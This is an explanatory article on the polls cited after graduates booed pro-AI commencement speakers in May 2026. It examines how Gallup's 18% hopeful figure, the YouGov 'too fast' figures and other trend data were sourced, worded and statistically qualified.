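# Polls on young Americans' views of AI cited after the May 2026 commencement boos

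## Which polls were cited when graduates booed AI in May 2026?

In May 2026, graduates at several US universities booed speakers who praised artificial intelligence (AI) at their graduation ceremonies. News outlets cited opinion polls to explain the booing, most often these three figures: about 70% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, more than half have a negative view of it, and 18% of young people feel hopeful about it. Only the last figure comes from a survey of young people.

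The first speech to draw wide attention was on 8 May, when Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, told graduates of the University of Central Florida that AI was the next industrial revolution. Graduates also booed the music executive Scott Borchetta at Middle Tennessee State University and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, at the University of Arizona. Schmidt spoke on Friday 15 May according to Axios' *The new college graduation ritual*, but CBS News' *Recent commencement speeches show students are souring on AI* says he spoke on the Sunday.

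### From three results to one sentence

The 18% is the oldest of the three figures. The polling company Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 between 24 February and 4 March 2026 for the Walton Family Foundation, a philanthropy, and GSV Ventures, an investment firm. Gallup calls this age group Gen Z, which Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* defines as people born from 1997 to 2012. The full results are in Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026). The funders announced them on 9 April, before the May boos, in a press release, Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026). The news site Axios reported the 18% straight away in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

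The 70% figure is rounded from 71% in the Economist/YouGov poll, which YouGov regularly runs online for the magazine *The Economist*. In the 9 to 11 May edition, YouGov asked 1,549 adult US citizens how they felt about the pace of AI's advance. In the published totals, 71% said it is moving too fast, 27% said the pace is right and 2% said it is too slow (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

On 17 May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cited the Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls together and added a third source. Readers could still tell the results apart. Axios credited the 18% to Gallup and gave the age range, credited "over 70%" to the Economist/YouGov poll, and cited "other YouGov polling" for a rise in negative views from 34% three years earlier to just over 50%. It also remarked that Caulfield could have avoided the jeers by checking the latest polls. Caulfield could have seen the Gallup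 figure, which had been public for four weeks, but not the 71%, because YouGov started interviewing the day after the speech.

The "just over 50%" is much harder to trace, since Axios gave neither a date nor a question for it. The starting figure of 34% exactly matches a result in YouGov (2025), which reported that in December 2024, 34% of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society. However, that was seventeen months before the Axios article, not three years. The share rose to 47% by June 2025. A June 2023 poll fits the timing better, but YouGov (2024) gives its result as 35%, and the poll used a different question, about the effects of various technologies.

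Axios' end point of "just over 50%" fits even less well. When YouGov (2026) asked about AI's effects on society between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 46% expected them to be negative. YouGov (2026) also reported a figure of 47% from an early March Economist/YouGov poll that offered different answer options. The closest match is the 51% who called themselves pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, in the same May poll that produced the 71%. Either Axios had a YouGov series with higher figures than these, or its trend combines the starting figure from one question with the final figure from another. The second seems more likely, but Axios' wording doesn't make clear which is true.

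A day later the news site Semafor ran all three figures in a sentence that began "Polls show that" and named no pollster. Axios was probably the source, since it had published the same three numbers the day before. Some of Semafor's omissions are harmless, such as shortening "over 70%" to 70%, but leaving out the age range matters more. In a story about graduation, "young people" suggests people of about 22, whereas Gallup's respondents were as young as 14, and 656 of the 1,572 were still at school.

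None of the three figures is a comparison between age groups, but the sentence citing them also came right after Semafor's claim that the backlash against AI was growing "especially among young people", so they seemed to support it. The 70% and the "over 50%" cover adults of all ages, and Gallup's 18% comes with no matching figure for older people. YouGov (2026) did break down its May result by age, and 64% of adults under 30 said AI is moving too fast, a smaller share than among adults as a whole.

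### A second 70%, and some other polls

A different 70% figure, unrelated to the pace of AI, circulated the same week. Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026), in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, a report for the Associated Press news agency, wrote that about 70% of college students see AI as a threat to their job prospects, citing a 2025 poll by the Institute of Politics at the Harvard Kennedy School. Anyone who read this report after Semafor's could easily mistake the two figures for the same finding. The Harvard figure is arguably better for explaining the booing at a graduation ceremony because it describes students, but it was older and concerned jobs.

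The phrase "a Gallup poll" can also mislead, because not every outlet that cited Gallup used the 18% figure. CBS News instead cited a separate Gallup result, that 43% of people aged 15 to 34 think it is a good time to find a job. That question is about the job market and doesn't mention AI, though Gallup suggested that worry about automation might partly explain the answers. Axios used the same number on 19 May, alongside a new Axios Harris poll on whether AI will harm people's job opportunities and wages.

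The table sets out the three figures that Semafor combined, with the Harvard figure for comparison.

| Figure | Pollster | Who answered | Field dates | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% hopeful | Gallup | 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 | 24 February to 4 March 2026 | Whether AI makes them hopeful (share who agree or strongly agree) |
| 70% "too fast" (exactly: 71%) | The Economist/YouGov | 1,549 adult citizens | 9 to 11 May 2026 | How they feel about the pace at which AI is advancing |
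| Over 50% negative | YouGov, edition not named by Axios | Adults of all ages | Not given; closest match 9 to 11 May 2026 | Not given; closest match is optimism or pessimism about AI's long-term impact on society (51% pessimistic) |
| About 70% see a threat | Harvard Institute of Politics, in Hollingsworth and Gecker | College students | 2025 | Whether AI threatens their job prospects |

### How 1,500 people stand for a country

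Gallup and YouGov each questioned around 1,500 people and drew conclusions about many millions. This works if the people are chosen at random. A random sample of that size will usually resemble the population it came from, in opinions as well as in age and sex, and the pollster can calculate how far off it is likely to be. Getting even a roughly random sample is difficult, and the two companies go about it differently.

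Gallup uses a probability-based panel, a standing group of respondents recruited by random selection. The Pew Research Center recruits its own panel of this type by drawing home addresses at random from across the country, which gives nearly every adult some chance of selection, according to its *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). Gallup recruits both by address and by dialling random phone numbers. Its panel contains only adults, so for this survey it reached 695 respondents aged 14 to 18 through parents on the panel. The other 877 were panel members aged 18 to 29.

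YouGov polls an opt-in panel of people who sign up themselves, and it pays them for answering. Because the panel is not a random sample, YouGov selects a mix of members meant to resemble the country and then weights their answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. The weights make the sample match the adult citizenry on age, sex, race, education, region, past vote and a few other things. In the May poll they ran from 0.052 to 6.612, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 127 times as much as the most lightly weighted.

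Weighting can only correct for the characteristics the pollster weights on. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and politics, YouGov's weights would not remove that difference, and it could shift the results of a question about AI. Probability-based panels have a milder version of the same problem, because many invitees never join.

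Pollsters report the effect of chance as a margin of sampling error, usually at 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 in 100 repeated samples would give a result within that margin of the true value. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half, where it is 2.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,549 people.

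YouGov reports 3.5 points, however, because of the weighting. Counting people unequally makes a sample less precise, and the resulting increase in variance is called the design effect. When the weights average one, a common approximation of it is one plus the square of their standard deviation. YouGov gives that standard deviation as 0.989, so the design effect is about 1.98, and multiplying the 2.5-point margin for a simple random sample by √1.98 gives 3.5. YouGov's 1,549 respondents therefore provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 780 people. Gallup reports 3.6 points for its 1,572 respondents, which implies a design effect of about 2.1, so the two polls are nearly equal in precision. But the formula assumes a random sample, which is roughly true of Gallup's and not of YouGov's, so YouGov's 3.5 points is best read as a minimum.

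When someone compares two polls of this size taken at different times, both contain sampling error, so the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points. A smaller change may well be chance.

Margins of error are larger for subgroups, meaning parts of a sample, such as adults under 30. Gallup gives a margin of 5.4 points for the 656 respondents still at school and 4.6 for the 916 who had left. In the Economist/YouGov poll, adults under 30 make up a fifth of the weighted sample, or about 310 people. If weighting affects their margin as much as it affects the full sample's, their margin is close to 8 points. In that case, 64% of them said AI is moving too fast, but the true figure could be anywhere from the mid-50s to the low 70s.

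These calculations don't account for how a question is worded, which Gallup's report cautions can introduce error of its own. The choice of answers offered can move a result by more than the margin of sampling error. YouGov's May question on the pace of AI offered three answers and no "not sure", so the three shares add up to 100%. In the next such poll, from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found 65% saying too fast, 22% about right and 1% too slow. The remaining 12% or so gave none of those answers, presumably because this time they could say they weren't sure. The "too fast" share was six points lower than three weeks earlier, but that doesn't necessarily mean worry about the pace of AI fell, because the "about right" share also dropped by five points. Among people who chose one of the three answers, "too fast" rose slightly, to 74%.

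Gallup also let respondents say they neither agreed nor disagreed that AI makes them hopeful. Eighteen percent agreed, but the other 82% include people who took no position.

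## What does it mean that 18% of young people feel hopeful about AI?

In Gallup's poll, 18% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with the statement "Artificial intelligence makes me hopeful." Gallup asked them to rate five statements that began "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." and ended with different feelings, using a five-point scale (strongly agree, agree, neither agree nor disagree, disagree, strongly disagree). For each feeling, Gallup reports the combined share who agreed or strongly agreed. The 82% not counted as hopeful therefore includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed, as well as those who disagreed.

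Hope came last of the five. Curiosity came first, at 49%, followed by anxiety at 42%, anger at 31% and excitement at 22%.

Readers of the news coverage could easily have missed the finding on curiosity. Gallup added curiosity to its list of feelings only in 2026, so comparisons with the 2025 survey leave it out, and the funders didn't mention it in their press release. In *Frustration, Skepticism* (Walsh, 2026), Zach Hrynowski, a senior education researcher at Gallup, said that the most prevalent emotions were now anger and anxiety. They were the most prevalent of the four feelings Gallup measured in both years, but not of all five. Gallup treats curiosity as a positive feeling when comparing frequent users of AI with people who never use it, but that is debatable, because people can also be curious about something they dread.

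News outlets also changed the statement slightly. The Star's *Gen Z is using AI, but doesn’t feel great about it* (2026), for example, reported that 18% "felt hopeful about AI", whereas Gallup's statement is about the effect AI has on the respondent. A student who expects AI to speed up medical research but also to take the job they trained for might be hopeful about AI in some sense and still not say that it makes them hopeful. The statement also doesn't specify what the hope is for. For this study, Gallup defined generative AI as technology that creates new content, such as writing or images, from a user's instructions. Respondents who had that definition in mind were probably thinking of chatbots and image generators more than of AI in laboratories or hospitals.

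### The other 82%

Gallup's report charts all five answers for each feeling, but its text, Gallup's article and the press release give only the combined "agree" share, which journalists repeated. The 18% figure therefore doesn't show how many of the other 82% disagreed and how many chose the middle answer. Someone who chose the middle might be indifferent or torn, or might never have thought about AI in terms of hope.

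The 2025 edition of the survey has better evidence on what people who aren't hopeful do feel. In Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 3,465 people aged 13 to 28, Gallup worked out how four of the feelings overlapped:

- 26% felt only positive emotions (excitement, hope or both)
- 30% felt only negative ones (anxiety, anger or both)
- 17% felt at least one of each
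- 27% felt none of the four

In 2025, 27% were hopeful and 36% were excited, which adds up to 63%. But only 43% felt at least one of the two (the 26% plus the 17%), so about 20% must have felt both. That leaves about 7% who were hopeful but not excited, and about 16% who were excited but not hopeful.

In 2025, 73% of respondents weren't hopeful about AI: 30% had only negative feelings, 27% had none of the four feelings, and 16% were excited, though some of them were also anxious or angry. Fewer than half of the people who weren't hopeful therefore had only negative feelings. Rounding could move each of these percentages by a point or so.

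The 2026 report has no such breakdown. Excitement and hope both fell over the year and anger rose, so the share with only negative feelings is probably higher than 30% now. But more people were excited (22%) than hopeful (18%), so at least 4% of respondents were excited by AI but are among the 82% who didn't say they felt hopeful.

In a later survey with Bentley University that asked for an overall judgement, Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good. That is far below the 82% who did not say they feel hopeful about AI, though the comparison is rough because the age ranges and questions differ.

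Respondents rated each feeling separately, so one person can count towards several of the percentages. The five shares for 2026 add up to 162%, so the average respondent agreed with about 1.6 of the five statements. At least 15% must have agreed with more than one. The real share is almost certainly much larger, because that minimum assumes that everyone who agreed with more than one statement agreed with all five, which is unlikely.

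These percentages can't be added together because some respondents reported more than one feeling. In 2026, 42% felt anxious and 31% felt angry, but that doesn't mean 73% had negative feelings. In 2025, adding the two figures would have given 63%, but the actual share was 47% because about 16% of respondents felt both. The share who felt excited or hopeful in 2026 could be anywhere from 22% to 40%, and it is near the bottom of that range if the two feelings still overlap as much as they did in 2025.

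### How far the figure applies to graduates

Gallup ran the survey online and reached the teenagers through their parents. A parent may also look over the answers, though it isn't obvious whether that would make a teenager's answers about AI more or less positive.

Gallup's 3.6-point margin of error applies to results near 50%. For a result of 18%, the margin is about 2.8 points, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 15% to 21%.

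A bigger problem with using the figure to explain a graduation ceremony is that many of the respondents were schoolchildren. People aged 14 to 18 were 44% of the sample but span only five of the sixteen years of age surveyed, so Gallup presumably gave them less weight. Gallup reports that 56% of school students use AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of Gen Z adults and 51% of Gen Z overall, which implies that school students make up about three eighths of the weighted sample. On whether AI will make learning harder, 80% of all respondents thought it likely. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the split as 74% of school students and 83% of adults, which implies a share of about a third. All these figures are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to a little over 40%.

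Gallup's report breaks down feelings about AI by how often people use it, but not by age, so it doesn't show how many 22-year-olds are hopeful. Some evidence hints that the figure would be below 18%. Hrynowski told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, a newsletter about young people, reports from the same survey that those aged 14 to 21 are less anxious about AI than those aged 22 and over. In 2025, school students were more likely to be excited than anxious, while adults were more likely to be anxious.

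None of this is about hope specifically, though hope and excitement were closely linked in 2025. To illustrate the possible size of the effect, suppose school students are a third of the weighted sample and 24% of them are hopeful. Then 15% of those who have left school would be hopeful. The 24% is invented, but a gap of that size between the two groups would be unremarkable.

Education, though, may make graduates more hopeful. In 2025, Gallup found that young workers with a bachelor's degree were more likely than those without one to use AI at work, and frequent users of AI tend to be more hopeful about it. On balance, I'd guess graduates are a little less hopeful than Gen Z as a whole, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

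### Who paid for the survey

Both funders have an interest in AI in education, of different kinds.

Descendants of Walmart founder Sam Walton and his wife Helen run the Walton Family Foundation, which has education as one of its three areas of work. According to its *Building the Foundational Skills for Future Student Success*, the foundation has committed more than $220 million in active grants to improving reading and maths up to eighth grade, partly through tools that make learning more personalised. It also helps fund a programme on AI for schools run by the education organisation Digital Promise. The first grants Digital Promise (2026) announced include one to Stanford University for a dataset for AI-assisted assessment and one to a Cornell group to compare speech recognition systems in educational settings.

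GSV Ventures has a more direct financial interest because it invests in young education-technology companies. Its past investments include Coursera, ClassDojo and Handshake, according to the ASU+GSV Summit's speaker profile, *Claire Zau*. The firm co-hosts the summit with Arizona State University. The Gallup results had a 20-minute session there on 14 April 2026, five days after publication. The summit's site also lists a video from the 2026 event called "AI is the New Key to Unlocking the American Dream".

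I think this makes the 18% only slightly less trustworthy. A firm that sells technology to schools would presumably prefer to hear that students are excited about AI, but the survey found the opposite. The foundation's incentives are more mixed, since young people's worry also supports the case for the kind of work it funds. In the press release, its education director, Romy Drucker, called on people to help students feel "confident, motivated and engaged in an AI world". But Gallup carried out the survey, used the same statements and scale for hope as for anger, and published the wording.

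The funders had more room to influence which subjects the survey covered and which results got attention. Only three of the 16 charts in Gallup's report are about feelings, and most of the others are about using AI, learning, school and work. The foundation published two quite different summaries on 9 April. The press release's headline used the word "resentment", which wasn't one of the five feelings in the survey. The other, Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Sees AI as Part of Their Future* (2026), led with the finding that 78% of students think AI should have a place in the classroom, and didn't mention anger or hope.

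The foundation also supports some of the publications that covered the survey. The 74, a nonprofit education news site, disclosed this support at the end of its article, and The Up and Up mentioned it too.

### What happens when people tick "hopeful" on a list

YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens a different kind of question between 31 March and 2 April 2026, about four weeks after Gallup finished. Respondents could select any number of words from a list of ten to describe how they felt about advances in AI. Of all adults, 23% selected "hopeful".

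In YouGov's poll, 26% of respondents aged 18 to 29 selected "hopeful", compared with 23% of all adults. Only 283 respondents were in that age group, so the margin of error on the 26% is between 6 and 7 points, and the three-point difference could easily be chance. YouGov's figures therefore don't support the conclusion that young people are less hopeful than adults in general, which someone might draw by comparing its 23% with Gallup's 18%.

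The table shows the five feelings from Gallup's survey, with YouGov's results for the three that were also on its list.

| Feeling | Gallup, aged 14 to 29 (agree or strongly agree) | YouGov, all adults (selected) | YouGov, aged 18 to 29 (selected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curious | 49% | 31% | 30% |
| Anxious | 42% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Angry | 31% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Excited | 22% | 16% | 22% |
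| Hopeful | 18% | 23% | 26% |

YouGov found more hope among young adults than Gallup did, by eight points. That gap is slightly larger than sampling error would usually produce, so chance is a possible explanation but not a very good one. The difference in age range doesn't explain the gap either. Gallup included teenagers and YouGov didn't, but if teenagers are more hopeful, leaving them out should have lowered YouGov's figure.

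The format of the question could explain some of the differences between the two polls. People usually endorse fewer items on a select-all list than when they have to answer about each item in turn, because they can skip a word without deciding whether it applies. That could explain why curiosity was 19 points lower among YouGov's young adults than in Gallup's survey, but not why excitement was the same in both or why hope was higher in YouGov's.

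My best guess is that the wording mattered more. People may find it easier to say they feel "hopeful" about "advances" in AI, since "advances" suggests progress and the future, than to say that AI "makes me" hopeful. YouGov's panel might also include more people who are comfortable with technology. The published results can't separate these explanations, which would take a survey that asked the same people both questions.

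In both polls, a minority of young people, roughly a fifth to a quarter, felt hopeful about AI. The polls can't be used to show that hope rose between early March and April, or to measure a gap between young and old by taking one number from each.

Not selecting a word is even weaker evidence of pessimism than giving a middle answer on Gallup's scale. In YouGov's survey, 74% of adults under 30 didn't select "hopeful", but only 44% of them expected AI's effects on society to be negative, and 30% expected them to be positive.

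## Was there a "meaningful shift" in Gen Z's feelings in one year?

Yes, the changes Gallup measured between early 2025 and early 2026 are far too large to be sampling error. But longer-running surveys suggest that young adults' opinion of AI was already getting worse before then.

In CBS News' *Why are more young people angry about AI?* (2026), the Gallup researcher Hrynowski told the network's Boston station that swings of seven to ten points in a year are a "meaningful shift" and "not just noise in the numbers". He was comparing the 2026 survey with the one Gallup carried out from 6 to 13 March 2025. Over the year, the share of Gen Z who said AI makes them excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who said it makes them hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. Anger rose from 22% to 31%, while anxiety barely changed, from 41% to 42%.

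CBS News mistakenly reported percentage-point changes as percentages. It said excitement was "14% less" than the year before, and that hope fell and anger rose by 9%. Hrynowski himself gave the changes in percentage points. Excitement fell from 36% to 22%; a 14% fall would have left it at 31%. In relative terms, excitement fell by nearly two fifths and hope by a third, while anger rose by about two fifths.

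Hrynowski told Walsh that nervousness and excitement were roughly in balance in 2025, but The Star quotes him as saying that even then Gen Z "weren't particularly positive". Both descriptions fit the 2025 figures, in which 43% felt excited or hopeful and 47% felt anxious or angry. The balance between excitement and anger has changed most, from a 14-point lead for excitement in 2025 to a nine-point lead for anger in 2026.

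### Could the changes be chance?

The first step in estimating how much of each change could be due to chance is to find each survey's effective sample size after weighting. The 2026 survey has a design effect of about 2.1, so it is as precise as a simple random sample of about 740 people.

The 2025 survey was more than twice as large, with 3,465 respondents. Gallup reported a margin of error of 2.4 points, which also implies a design effect of about 2.1, and therefore an effective sample of about 1,670.

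The margin of error on a change combines the uncertainty of both surveys:

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the effective sample sizes. For hope, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73/1,670 + 0.18 × 0.82/740), or 3.5 points. The nine-point fall could therefore be anywhere from about 5.5 to 12.5 points, which is well above zero. If the 2025 survey had been as small as the 2026 one, the margin would have been 4.2 points, but the conclusion would have been the same.

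| AI makes me ... | 2025 | 2026 | Change (points) | Margin on the change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | −14 | ±3.8 |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | −9 | ±3.5 |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | +9 | ±3.9 |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | +1 | ±4.3 |

Three of the four changes are more than twice their margins of error, so they would still count as real if the true uncertainty were double what the formula gives. Doubling is a useful allowance because the formula covers only sampling error. For the fourth, anxiety, the data fit anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about five.

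Even if Gallup compared a few dozen answers across the two years and publicised the largest changes, that selection can't explain the rise in anger. At 95% confidence, about one in 20 answers that hadn't really changed would still seem to have moved. But the rise in anger, the least certain of the three changes, is about 4.5 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a change that large less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

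Hrynowski's seven-point threshold is also reliable for questions put to the whole sample, where the margin on a change is only about 4.3 points even for results near 50%. It is less reliable for subgroups such as those still at school, for whom the margin is about 6.3 points. Gallup reports an increase from 47% to 52% in the share of these students who expect to need AI skills in further education, but that change is within the margin. The share who think they will know how to use AI in daily life after leaving school rose from 44% to 56%, a clear and positive change.

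Gen Z's worry about AI's effect on critical thinking didn't grow along with the anger. The share who thought AI would hurt their ability to think carefully about information fell from 49% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. By the calculation above, that drop is more than chance would usually produce, yet Gallup describes concern about critical thinking as not significantly different from 2025. Gallup may have tested something other than the share expecting harm, such as the balance between help and harm.

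### What the calculation can't rule out

Even if a significance test shows that two samples differ by more than chance would explain, opinion among young people may not have changed by that amount, because something about the survey might have changed too.

Much of the survey method stayed the same. Both surveys were online, used the Gallup Panel, offered the same statements for the four feelings and took place at nearly the same time of year. Children reached through their parents made up 42% of respondents in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Some people may have answered both surveys, which would probably make the estimate of the change more precise than the table suggests.

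Gallup is following a generation as it ages, so the age range moved from 13–28 in 2025 to 14–29 in 2026. That could matter, because Hrynowski says the oldest members are the angriest. But the two surveys share the ages from 14 to 28, and each year of age is only about a sixteenth of the group. If feelings at every age had stayed the same, hope would have fallen by only about six points even if every 13-year-old in 2025 was hopeful and no 29-year-old in 2026 was. With a more believable gap, say 35% of 13-year-olds and 15% of 29-year-olds, it would have fallen by just over one point.

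Gallup might also have happened to reach people who were less keen on AI. But the 2026 sample had slightly more frequent users, who tend to be more positive. 51% used AI weekly or daily, compared with 47% in 2025, and even daily users had become less excited and hopeful. The samples could still differ in ways that don't show up in AI use, such as politics or job prospects, though Gallup's weighting may correct for some of these.

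The new statement about curiosity is harder to dismiss, because it could account for some of the fall in excitement and hope. In 2025, respondents who found AI interesting but not thrilling could express a positive feeling only by agreeing that it made them excited or hopeful. In 2026 they could also agree that it made them curious, and might then have felt less need to agree with the other two statements, especially if the curiosity statement came first. The new statement doesn't explain the nine-point rise in anger, since being able to say that AI makes them curious wouldn't lead people to say that it makes them angry.

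The published results also don't show how far people moved, because for 2025 Gallup gave only the combined "agree" share for each feeling. The nine-point fall in hope could mean that young people have cooled on AI, if most of it went to the middle answer, or that they have turned against it, if most went to disagreement. The increase in anger suggests that at least some have turned against it.

News around the time of the interviews could have temporarily affected the answers. The 74 mentions two court cases in which juries found against social media companies over harm to young people, and Hrynowski thinks that distrust of social media may be extending to AI. The verdicts probably came too late to affect the poll, since they were in March 2026 and Gallup stopped interviewing on 4 March, but earlier coverage of the trials might have had some influence.

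The biggest limitation is that the comparison uses only two surveys. If Gen Z was unusually hopeful in early 2025 or unusually pessimistic in early 2026, a passing mood could look like a trend. Only a longer series of surveys can distinguish the two.

### When did young people's views start to worsen?

Gallup has such a series, though with a different question. Every spring since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked US adults whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 36% to 47%, the largest increase in any age group.

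Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has data going back to 2021. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the negative answer to each question.

| Answer and age group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
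| AI does more harm than good, ages 18 to 29 | Not asked | Not asked | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| AI does more harm than good, all adults | Not asked | Not asked | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| More concerned than excited, ages 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| More concerned than excited, all adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

In the Bentley survey, opinion of AI among all adults returned in 2026 to roughly its 2023 level. The difference between 40% and 39% is well within sampling error. Young adults' opinion fell to a new low, 17 points more negative than in 2023.

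The average for all adults obscures this because older people's views first moved the other way. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributed most of the drop from 40% to 31% to people over 30 and said younger people's views had hardly changed. If adults under 30 are about a fifth of the population, the figures imply that the share of older adults seeing more harm than good fell from roughly 42% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, then rose to 37% in 2026. Young adults started out less negative than older adults but have since become more negative than them.

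Young adults' views had already worsened by nine points between 2024 and 2025, while the figure for all adults stayed at 31%. The change was easy to miss because Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) focused on the improvement since 2023, although it noted that younger people tended to be more sceptical. Gallup's March 2025 Gen Z survey, the baseline in Hrynowski's comparison, probably came partway through a decline.

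Sampling error is a bigger problem here than in the Gen Z survey. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults from 4 to 11 May 2026, and Gallup (2025) interviewed 3,007 a year earlier, with a margin of error of 2.8 points for the full sample. Gallup doesn't give a margin for young adults. If they are a fifth of each sample and weighting affects them as much as everyone else, the 11-point rise since 2025 has a margin of about 8.5 points, so it is only just statistically significant. The 17-point rise since 2023 has a margin of about seven points and is much less likely to be due to chance.

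Other answers in the Bentley survey support the one-year change. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% to 75%. The 2026 figure is also higher than in 2023, when *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (Marken and Nicola, 2023) put it at two thirds. On the same rough assumptions, each of these one-year changes is larger than its margin of error. The three changes aren't independent confirmations, because the same people answered all the questions, but a quirk in the wording of one question is unlikely to have produced the whole result.

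The interviews also took place before most of the publicity about the booing. They began four days before Caulfield's speech and ended before Schmidt's.

### Do other pollsters find the same thing?

The Bentley survey and the Gen Z survey both draw on the Gallup Panel, so a problem with the panel could affect both. Pew Research Center has a separate panel, and its results for adults under 30 show a similar trend. Concern rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026, but it had risen by the same amount the year before, and the largest jump, 13 points, was between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Most of the increase among people aged 30 and over came in those first two years, while concern among younger adults has kept rising, apart from a small dip in 2024.

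Pew's survey was about the same size as Bentley's, so an eight-point change among its young adults is about the most that sampling error could produce, but the 24-point rise over five years is too large to be sampling error. But Pew conducted its latest survey from 22 to 28 June 2026, after the graduation season, so some of the most recent increase could be a reaction to the boos and the coverage of them.

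In Pew's polls, the share of adults under 30 who are more excited than concerned about AI fell by only three points in the past year, from 14% to 11%, whereas Gallup's excitement figure fell by 14 points. Much of the difference comes from the questions. Gallup lets people say AI makes them both excited and anxious, but Pew asks which feeling is stronger and puts people who feel both equally in a middle group. Pew's excited share had already dropped from 25% in 2021, so by 2025 it had less room to fall.

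Telephone polls provide a check on online panels. Quinnipiac University uses live interviewers who call random landline and mobile numbers. Its *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from April of that year, found that 44% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 19 to 23 March, found that 55% did. Part of that rise came from people making up their minds, because the share giving no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among those with an opinion, the negative share rose from about 54% to about 62%.

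This result is for adults of all ages, so it doesn't confirm the change in Gen Z specifically. It does show that people outside Gallup's panel also became more negative between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and that Gen Z's shift was partly national. It is uncertain when in that year the shift happened. In the YouGov series on AI's effects on society, the share of adults expecting negative effects rose sharply between December 2024 and June 2025 and was almost the same the following spring. If young people followed that pattern, much of the change Gallup found in early 2026 could have been nearly a year old.

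Gen Z's trust in AI-generated information hardly changed in Quinnipiac University's polls. In April 2025, 30% of Gen Z adults said they could trust it most or almost all of the time. In March 2026, 26% did, a small change for a subgroup. The share who said "hardly ever" also fell slightly, from 27% to 25%. Young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell much further over roughly the same period. The questions and samples differ, but the contrast suggests that a lower opinion of AI's answers wasn't why young people soured on it.

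## Do 70% of Americans think AI is moving too fast?

A clear majority do, but 70% is at the high end of what pollsters found in 2026. In most polls the share was between 60% and 65%. Much of the difference comes from whether respondents could answer "not sure".

The figure in the news comes from the Economist/YouGov poll of 9 to 11 May, which asked 1,549 people "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" 71% chose "It's moving too fast" over "It's moving at the right pace" and "It's moving too slowly". The margin of sampling error on that figure is about 3.2 points, so 70% is a fair rounding, but Axios' "over 70%" is slightly more exact than the data allow.

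In the published questionnaire, this is the first of four questions about AI and immediately follows one on affirmative action. Answering the questions about AI and jobs first might have made respondents more worried about AI's pace, but if YouGov kept to the published order, those questions came later.

According to YouGov, most Democrats (77%), independents (69%) and Republicans (68%) said AI is moving too fast.

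### What changed when people could say "don't know"

Three weeks later, YouGov asked 1,604 adult citizens a differently worded question in its poll for the Economist: "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" 65% said too quickly. This time "Don't know" was an option, and 12% chose it.

The fall from 71% to 65% is larger than the margin of error on the change (about 4.6 points), so anyone comparing the two headline figures could reasonably conclude that worry had eased. In its article on the second poll, YouGov gave both figures and called the earlier question "similar", but didn't mention the extra answer.

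Excluding people who said they didn't know, the fall becomes a three-point rise, to 74% (65 out of 88). That rise could be due to chance.

In May, undecided people had to pick a side. If nobody changed their mind between the two polls, the 12% who were undecided must have split into 6% for "too fast", 5% for "the right pace" and 1% for "too slowly", since the May shares for those answers were higher by those amounts. That split is believable, and would mean that people without a firm view lean towards "too fast", but less strongly than everyone else.

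The party results also fit the explanation that the new answer caused the fall. In the second poll, 22% of independents gave an answer other than "too quickly" or "about the right pace", compared with 9% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans. Nearly all of these people must have said they didn't know. The "too fast" share fell by ten points among independents, six among Democrats and two among Republicans, so the groups with more undecided people had larger falls. However, changes of less than about eight points in groups this small could be chance.

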